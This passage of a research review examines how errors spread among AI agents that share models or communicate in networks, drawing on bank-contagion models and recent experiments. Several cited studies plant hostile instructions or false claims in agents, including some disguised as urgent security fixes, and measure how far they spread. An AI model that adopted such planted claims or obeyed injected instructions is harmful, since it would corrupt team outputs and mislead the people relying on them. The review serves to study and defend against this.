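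The table applies their model to the five sources. The first row describes an agent with fallback suppliers and a reliable way to tell which answer is right.

| What the agent needs | Failures if sources are independent | Failures at a correlation of 0.6 | Failures if sources always err together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one source right | 0.001% | 1.1% | 10% |
| A majority right | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10% |
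| All five right | 41% | 27% | 10% |

Sources that share a model tend to fail together. This hurts agents that use their sources as backups, but it helps agents that need every source, because the same number of errors spoils fewer tasks when the errors coincide.

Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping. If each source is right with probability a and the correlation is ρ, the error of an unlimited majority is

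Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. For sources that are right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, the result is 4.9%, about half the error of a single source.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns repeated attempts at competition mathematics, uses a simpler measure. N attempts are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is now the average correlation between the errors themselves. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. Giving the attempts different reasoning strategies seemed a natural way to make their errors less alike, but it did not work. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same kind of limit and concludes that agents should examine the reasoning behind answers instead of just counting them.

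Other tests confirm that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several leading suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

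Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. This gap overstates the effect of shared errors, because weak applicants should rank low everywhere.

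In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Shared errors explain only part of this shortfall, because the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one. These results all come from tests and simulations, so they are evidence that models share mistakes, but not that a shared mistake has caused a population of agents in actual use to fail.

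A fault in a shared model doesn't need links to spread, because it is already present in every agent that runs the model. When shocks hit several banks at once, the losses still reach other banks through links. In the ten-bank example, five simultaneous shocks cut the threshold for each from 10 to 2. Shocks of 2.1 at five banks bring down all ten in the complete network, though any one of them alone would bring down only the bank it hit. Cutting links can protect some of the other five banks.

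Nagaraj and Lee describe a minimum level of risk that adding agents to a fleet can't reduce. In their example, each agent's own mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15, and these mistakes average out in a large fleet. A fault in the shared model occurs 3% of the time and adds a harm of 1 for every agent, so average harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. But the worst 5% of cases include all the shared faults, so three fifths of them involve a shared fault, and average harm per agent across the worst 5% is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75.

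This calculation does not include the number of agents or the links between them, so dividing the network into segments leaves the figure at 0.75. The part due to the shared model can fall only if the fault becomes rarer or less harmful, or if fewer agents are exposed to it. If half the agents moved to a second model whose faults were just as frequent but independent, the figure would fall to 0.66. With ten such models, it would be about 0.32. Li and Hai, and Kim and colleagues, measured an overlap in errors, which suggests that the real gains would be smaller.

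Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no model in common can still do harm at the same time if they copy one another more under stress, so using different models may not be enough to prevent it. In their example, average harm is 0.17 but reaches 0.29 in the worst 5% of cases. They call the assumption that agents copy more under stress a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, language models acting as financial traders followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. The experiment did not test behaviour under stress.

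### Harmful reliance and missing links

Agents may fail together because they share a fault or because they rely on one another, and the two can look the same from outside. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) draw this distinction in a catalogue of risks in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They use the term "strong coupling" for agents following others despite the harm those others are doing. This is a form of contagion, and they separate it from cases in which agents reach the same decision independently. Independent checks can break a chain of reliance, but they are of little use against a shared fault if the checker has it too.

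Darius and colleagues drew their risks from published research and from two thought experiments of their own. In the first, agents run an electricity grid, from household appliances and groups of homes that sell power together up to trade between countries. The researchers chose the grid because a failure there could cause blackouts as well as financial losses, and they use it to explore herding among trading agents, collusion over prices and signals that agents develop among themselves. The second concerns welfare systems, where one agent's mistaken assessment of a person could spread to other agents and turn into an informal ranking of citizens.

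The catalogue also lists too few links as a risk. In one experiment it cites, two agents that had to collect items but could not communicate chased each other instead of dividing up the area. In another, two agents kept blocking each other in a narrow passage. Cutting links between agents can therefore cause failures, much as banks that stop lending to one another lose their insurance against withdrawals.

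Darius and colleagues also describe how safe agents can form an unsafe system. They cite experiments in which the behaviour of a group of language models could not be predicted by combining results from each model alone. They also cite Rushby's argument that safe components can produce unsafe behaviour through interactions nobody anticipated or through unexpected behaviour along known connections. Bank networks have the second problem, since a sound bank can be part of a fragile network. Unanticipated interactions are more typical of agents. Loans are contracts that a regulator can ask to see, but an agent may come to rely on another agent's web page or shared file without anyone recording the link. Even the people who run an agent network may therefore not know how dense it is.

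### One vendor's fault at 220 simulated banks

Copied errors and divided losses can occur in the same system. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates banks that buy AI services, such as fraud screening and credit decisions, from shared vendors. When a vendor has a fault, its customers each receive a copy of it, and banks that run into trouble pass losses to one another through loans. The simulation has 60 vendors, 220 banks, about 2,500 service links and 1,400 loans between banks. All the data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading any figure as a forecast.

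The process has three steps, repeated each day for about a month:

- An infected vendor passes the fault, with a 10% chance, to each vendor that shares a customer with it, and has an 18% chance of fixing its own.
- Each infected vendor may damage the operations of the banks it serves, with a higher chance at banks that depend more on AI.
- Badly damaged banks impose losses on other banks in proportion to the loans between them. A bank defaults when these losses exceed a set fraction of its capital.

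Leytes compared faults that start at vendors of different importance.

| Where the fault starts | Banks damaged at the peak | Average loss (billions of dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the most important vendors | 128 | 1,612 |
| One vendor of middling importance | 71 | 194 |
| Ten minor vendors | about 27 | close to 0 |
| Two of the most important vendors | 187 | 3,021 |

The number of faults mattered much less than the number of banks that depended on the faulty vendor. The most heavily used vendor served 194 of the 220 banks. When a fault started at one of the most important vendors, 128 banks suffered damage, but only about eight defaulted. The damage spread widely because of copying, but the banks' capital kept most of the damaged banks from defaulting.

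Faults at two important vendors together caused slightly less than twice the loss from a fault at one. In the ten-bank example, by contrast, two shocks could do far more harm together than separately. This difference probably arises because the largest vendors share most of their customers, so a second fault affects few banks that the first hasn't already damaged.

The simulation's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an infected vendor has a 10% chance each day of passing the fault to each vendor it shares a customer with. The average vendor shares a customer with 41 others, so a wide outbreak is almost certain. But sharing a customer doesn't obviously let a fault pass between two vendors, and the simulation provides no evidence that it happens at this rate. The second assumption is that damaged banks impose losses on others before they default. In the balance-sheet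 models, by contrast, a bank whose fraud screening breaks down still repays its loans in full as long as its buffer lasts.

Leytes also varied the density of lending between banks. With 50% more loans, the average loss after a fault at a top vendor rose by 31%. The loss that only 5% of runs exceeded rose by 42% according to the scenario table, though the text gives 31% for this figure too. With half the original number of loans, it fell by 22%. Leytes takes this as support for the view that dense networks suffer more from large shocks. But if each loan stayed the same size as loans were added, total lending also grew by 50%, and the larger exposures alone could explain the rise in losses, whatever the pattern of links.

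## When errors spread through networks of language-model agents

Links between language-model agents let them compare answers, but also spread mistakes. During 2025 and 2026, researchers measured both effects in small networks. Most of them compared networks that differed in more than density, so isolating the effect of the extra links takes some care.

### A minimum and a maximum number of links

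Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a network can be accurate and also limit the spread of errors. To model accuracy, they assume that each agent has its own answer, receives one from every neighbour and follows the majority, so an agent with d links counts d + 1 votes. They also assume that the answers are independent and that each has the same chance of being right.

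If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent with 2 links is right 72% of the time, one with 8 links 83%, and one with 14 links just under 89%. A fifteenth link does not improve accuracy, because it makes the number of votes even and a coin toss settles ties. A sixteenth raises accuracy to just over 90%.

For error control, Niu and colleagues follow a single false claim. An agent that receives the claim either rejects it or adopts it, and an adopter passes it on until something corrects the adopter. Two quantities matter besides the number of links per agent, k:

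- q, the chance that an agent adopts the claim on receiving it;
- τ, the average number of times an adopter sends the claim over each of its links before correction.

Early on, each adopter creates on average

R = q × τ × k

new adopters. As in Nagaraj and Lee's formula for compromised agents, the claim dies out if R is below 1 and can multiply if R is above 1. What Niu and colleagues add is the accuracy requirement. If agents need at least k* links to reach the accuracy target, a network in which all agents have the same number of links meets both requirements only when

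k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

When agents have different numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links replaces k. This eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of links, so distributing the same number of links unevenly doesn't make a network safer. The safest network that meets the accuracy target gives every agent exactly k* links.

Niu and colleagues apply this to 32 agents with the 65% accuracy above, a 90% target and τ = 0.12. Each agent needs at least 16 links.

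| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | R with 16 links each | R with all 31 links each | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

In the first case, errors die out at any density, so every agent can be linked to every other. An intermediate density works best only in the second case. In the third, a network sparse enough to contain errors has at most 12 links per agent, which is too few to meet the accuracy target. The range of workable densities disappears once q exceeds about 0.52, but anything that makes agents reject more false claims restores it.

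Niu and colleagues also simulated the spread of the claim 21,000 times, counting an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted it. When q was 1/3, outbreaks rose from 4.6% of runs with 16 links to 19.6% with 30. When q was 2/3, they rose from 26.6% to 58.4%. The rise was gradual, with no jump where R passes 1, as expected in such a small network.

### When each agent has a fixed message budget

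So far, an agent with more links sends more messages. Suppose instead that each adopter sends the claim b times in total, divided over its links. The growth factor is then

R = q × b

at any density. Niu and colleagues prove this for every network in which each agent can send to at least one other. With b at 1.8, the three values of q give 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, whether agents have 8 links or 30. Outbreaks in the simulations still varied somewhat with density, from 15.8% to 28.2% of runs when R was 1.2, because R describes only the start of the spread.

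Gai and Kapadia also hold total exposure fixed, but in their model enough links stop contagion because each loss falls below the lender's capital buffer. In the agent network, doubling the number of neighbours halves each one's chance of adopting the claim, so adding links neither spreads the error further nor contains it. An agent that adopted a claim only after hearing it several times would have something closer to a buffer.

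The minimum of 16 links is less certain than the maximum because it depends on the agents answering independently. Li and Hai measured a correlation of about 0.6 between different models. At that correlation, by their formula, a majority vote of agents that are each right 65% of the time is at most 69% accurate, so no number of links would bring it to 90%. Reaching 90% would require a correlation below about 0.09.

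The two limits also rest on different assumptions about how often answers cross a link. The accuracy calculation assumes that every neighbour's answer arrives, while the error calculation assumes that a false claim crosses each link only 0.12 times on average. If correct answers travelled no more readily than false ones, an agent with 16 links would receive answers from about two neighbours, and a majority vote among the three of them would be right only 72% of the time. The model does produce an intermediate range, but where that range falls in any actual system is unknown.

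### Six agents and a displayed reliability rule

Niu and colleagues then tested how errors spread among six agents, each a copy of the language model grok-4.3. They connected the agents in a ring (two links each), a denser network (four links each) and a complete network (five links each), and used the same 36 fictional two-choice tasks in all three. One agent started each run with a false answer. Every other agent had a private source labeled 74% to 90% reliable and saw the false report labeled 80% reliable.

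| Links per agent | Neighbours who adopted the false answer in the first round (36 tasks) | Share of exposed neighbours who adopted it | Final share of the other five agents (12 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 33% |

In all 420 decisions, the model followed the displayed reliabilities. It adopted the false report when its own source was listed as 74% or 78% reliable, answered that it was unsure at 80%, and kept its own answer at 82% or above. The first-round figures therefore follow from the design. Two of the six sources were less reliable than the false report, so on average a third of an agent's neighbours would adopt it. Taking a third of 2, 4 and 5 neighbours gives the three figures.

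The design also explains why the final reach stopped rising after four links. With four links, the false answer already reached every agent with a weak source, and no other agent would accept it. In the ring, agents that kept their own answers could block the false answer from reaching an agent with a weak source, much as safe banks separate vulnerable ones.

Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily models pick up one another's mistakes. They did not find that an intermediate density worked best. The ring spread the error least, and the experiment did not measure whether extra links improve accuracy, so it could not have identified a density at which any such benefit balances the spread of error.

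### The same error in chains, stars and meshes

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more natural error, which spread much more widely. In six widely used frameworks for building agent teams, the first agent received a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. The error moved step by step along chains, spread to every agent in star networks once the hub adopted it, and reached nearly all agents in mesh networks within three steps.

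Their model gives each message from an agent that holds the error a chance β of passing it on, and each agent that holds it a chance δ of dropping it in each round. The error grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is again the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, the kind of quantity that decides whether write-downs between banks grow. Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to four structures.

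| Structure | β | δ | Agents with the error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but the growth condition is little help in judging the effect of density. The agents almost never dropped the error, so δ is close to zero and nearly any network meets the condition. In the mesh, ρ(A) would have to be below 0.07 to prevent growth, and two agents that write to each other already have a ρ(A) of 1. If messages in the chain only flow forwards, its ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, yet the error reached 92% of the agents. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

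In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responds to errors in its input. They then added up the effects along every path that messages take to predict how strongly the final output would change. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. The effect of an error therefore depends on how agents handle it as well as which agents receive it.

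The mesh in the table has the most links and the lowest β. Perhaps each message influences an agent less when the agent receives many, which would put real agents between two cases, one where every link has a fixed strength and one where a fixed total strength is divided among the links. But β also reflects any other difference between the structures, so we cannot tell from the table whether this explanation is correct.

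The clearest structural effect Xie and colleagues found was that errors spread further from hubs. In two star-shaped systems, an error that started at the hub reached all the agents, while one that started at an outer agent reached 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. Density can't explain this difference, because the links within each system were the same wherever the error started.

### Checking messages without cutting links

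Xie and colleagues also tried to contain errors without changing the network. Their software intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It returns contradicted claims to the sender for correction. The three versions differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. "Speed" passes them on with a warning, "Balanced" investigates those from hubs, and "Strict" investigates all of them.

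The tests used planted false claims, some worded to look authoritative. In the comparison case, each agent reviewed its own output.

| Method | Runs with an uncorrupted final result | Tokens per usable, uncorrupted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 57,610 |

Investigating only the hubs' uncertain claims was almost as effective as investigating everything, and used about half the resources. But when Xie and colleagues let the software identify false claims without blocking them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

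Despite these averages, false claims presented as urgent security fixes still corrupted 23% of runs in the star-shaped system under all three versions. In the model, such checks lower β and raise δ, so operators can reduce contagion without removing the links that agents use to share information.

### From a full network to a chain

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, came closest to varying density step by step. They put six GPT-3.5 agents in a fully linked network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. To measure harm, they took 500 questions the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer and recorded how often the team's final answer became wrong. To measure benefit, they took 500 questions the team had got wrong and gave one agent the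 right answer.

The score for harmful influence was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full network, while the score for helpful influence was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density, as one would expect if links spread both right and wrong answers.

These percentages understate the effect of the links because the score gives less weight to agents with more links. It counts a changed answer as 1/√d, where d is the number of links the responsible agent has. This weight is 0.45 for every agent in the full network and at least 0.71 in the chain. If the percentages are relative changes, one agent's answer was at least 1.7 times as likely to decide the outcome in the full network as in the chain, whether that answer was right or wrong.

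Moderate density improved accuracy only slightly. When Shen and colleagues later compared networks using the stronger model GPT-4o on six sets of test questions, accuracy averaged 84.5% for chains, 85.3% for random networks and 82.2% for complete ones. The difference of less than one point between chains and random networks is weak evidence that moderate density is best, although complete networks do look worse than both.

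Changing the number of links also changed the number of messages and the distance between agents. Among six agents, the full network has 15 links and the chain has 5, so three times as many messages pass between agents in the full network. An answer from the first agent reaches the last in one step in the full network but needs five in the chain, where each agent on the way can correct it or leave it out.

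*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) shows that path length has large effects of its own when agents report upwards through tiers. Research agents that received a single search result mentioned it in their next turn only 57% of the time. Allowing for misunderstood instructions as well, He estimates that two tiers deliver about 54% of the findings that one tier would. But with 100 findings, the agent at the top reads ten summaries instead of 100 separate items, so it has fewer chances to pick up an error. The chain used by Shen and colleagues may therefore have limited errors because it was long, not because it was sparse.

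In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 851 recorded runs of agent teams and found that the kinds of failure differed between team structures. Agents in staged pipelines were especially prone to withholding or ignoring information. The study did not measure how far errors spread.

Chains were not always the most robust, either. When Shen and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one agent, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, which is in tension with the study's main finding. A likely reason is that everything in a chain has to pass through each middle agent, so the damage depends heavily on which agent goes wrong, and an average over all six agents doesn't show that variation.

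### Teams whose members never talk

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that agents that never communicated did worst, whereas they should have done best if links only spread errors. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving every system the same total computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and test, covering nine models and six sets of tasks such as financial research and software repair.

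| Structure | Tasks completed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Reported error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Team with no links between members | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator linked to all members | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some links between members | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

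The last column does not mean that the unlinked team failed 17 times as often as one agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a related limit, that n independent, unchecked agents can fail at most n times as often as one.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. That is odd for unlinked teams, whose agents do not coordinate, and Kim, Gu and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in them. By their estimate, teams actually failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figure did not significantly predict performance by itself once they accounted for other features of the teams.

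Contradictory statements affected 16.8% of the work of unlinked teams, 11.5% when everyone was linked and 9.1% with a coordinator, which suggests that communication catches mistakes. But the system also joined the unlinked members' answers together without anyone comparing them. A majority vote, which needs no links between members, might have removed much of the disadvantage.

The last two rows offer the closest comparison to a change in density, since they differ in whether some members of a coordinated team also talk to one another. With this added communication, task completion fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, while coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

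The kind of task mattered far more than any of this. Teams did anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent, depending on the task. They gained most on financial research, which can be split into parts that agents do in parallel. Every team structure did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

### One extra path for the evidence

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a link can absorb failures. The researchers dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three models. Their basic workflow is a chain in which a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides. A second version adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent. A third has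 a supervisor who instructs the worker and checks the result.

Across 15,882 faults, the version with the extra link completed 53.0% of tasks, the chain 3.3% and the supervised version 3.2%. When the message with the worker's evidence never arrived, the extra link raised success by about 66 percentage points. When the message arrived with its content altered, the gain was 41 to 42 points. But when the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the gain was below 0.7 points, because both paths then depended on the same missing evidence.

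The overall figure of 53.0% therefore depends a lot on where Zhou and colleagues placed the faults. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the message that the extra link bypasses, and the extra link always carried an undamaged copy. If the worker itself had made a mistake, both paths would have carried it.

The extra link also did little to reduce failures that gave no warning. Among runs with complete records, these occurred in 17.6% of runs in the chain and 16.6% with the extra link. Most involved messages that looked normal but had missing or wrong content. A second copy of a message helps only if the receiving agent notices that the copies differ and can tell which to trust.

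Switching models made much less difference than adding the link. Among comparable runs, it rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for switching to the workflow with the extra link.

### Which experiments changed density

The table separates the change in links from whatever changed along with it.

| Experiment | Change in links | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues, first round | 2, 4 or 5 per agent | Total exposure to the error |
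| Niu and colleagues, full spread | 2, 4 or 5 per agent | Total exposure, path length, clustering |
| Xie and colleagues | Chain, star or mesh | Hubs, path length, message volume |
| Shen and colleagues | From 15 in total down to 5 | Path length, message volume |
| Kim, Gu and colleagues | None, through a coordinator, or all to all | Message volume, how the team combines answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | One extra | A shorter path and an undamaged second copy |

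Only the experiment in the first row isolates the number of neighbours, and the displayed reliabilities determined its result in advance. Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence about density among agents that could respond freely, and Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence about adding a single link. No experiment added links while holding each sender's total number of messages fixed, so the prediction that density has no effect on early growth under that condition is still untested with real models.

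### Is there a threshold in the size of an error?

In the model of Acemoglu et al., the complete network goes from being the safest to one of the least safe once a shock exceeds the banks' combined buffers. To test for the same reversal among agents, an experiment would have to vary the size or number of errors at several network densities. Niu et al., Xie et al. and Shen et al. each started with a single faulty agent or claim. Yu et al. compared giving an error to one agent with giving the same error to all of them, but a threshold between those two settings can't be located without testing more settings.

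Zhou and colleagues came closest, in a small follow-up test with 18 runs per setting. With the extra link, all 18 runs succeeded when the fault struck one path for the evidence, and all 18 failed when it struck both. The change is abrupt, but it depends on the number of paths the fault reaches rather than its severity. There was also no reversal, since the workflow with the extra link did no worse when both paths failed than the chain, which had already failed at the first fault.

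A threshold in error size could still arise if agents average numbers, since averaging divides an error much as lenders divide a loss. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the fact that averaging k independent estimates divides the variance of their random error by k. Suppose ten agents each average all ten of their estimates, and each can tolerate an error of 5 in the result. If one estimate is off by 40, every average is off by 4 and no agent fails. If it is off by 60, every average is off by 6 and all ten fail. If the agents instead average within two separate groups of five, either error causes all five agents in the affected group to fail.

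Agents that follow a majority would instead be misled only when more than half of the answers they see are wrong. If four of the ten agents are wrong, a vote among all ten still gives the right answer, but if they vote in two groups of five, the wrong answers may win in one group. If six are wrong, the vote among all ten misleads everyone, but one of the two groups can still be right. Both examples reproduce the banks' reversal, with tolerance or a majority in place of capital. So far the reversal among agents is only arithmetic, and these experiments did not test for it.
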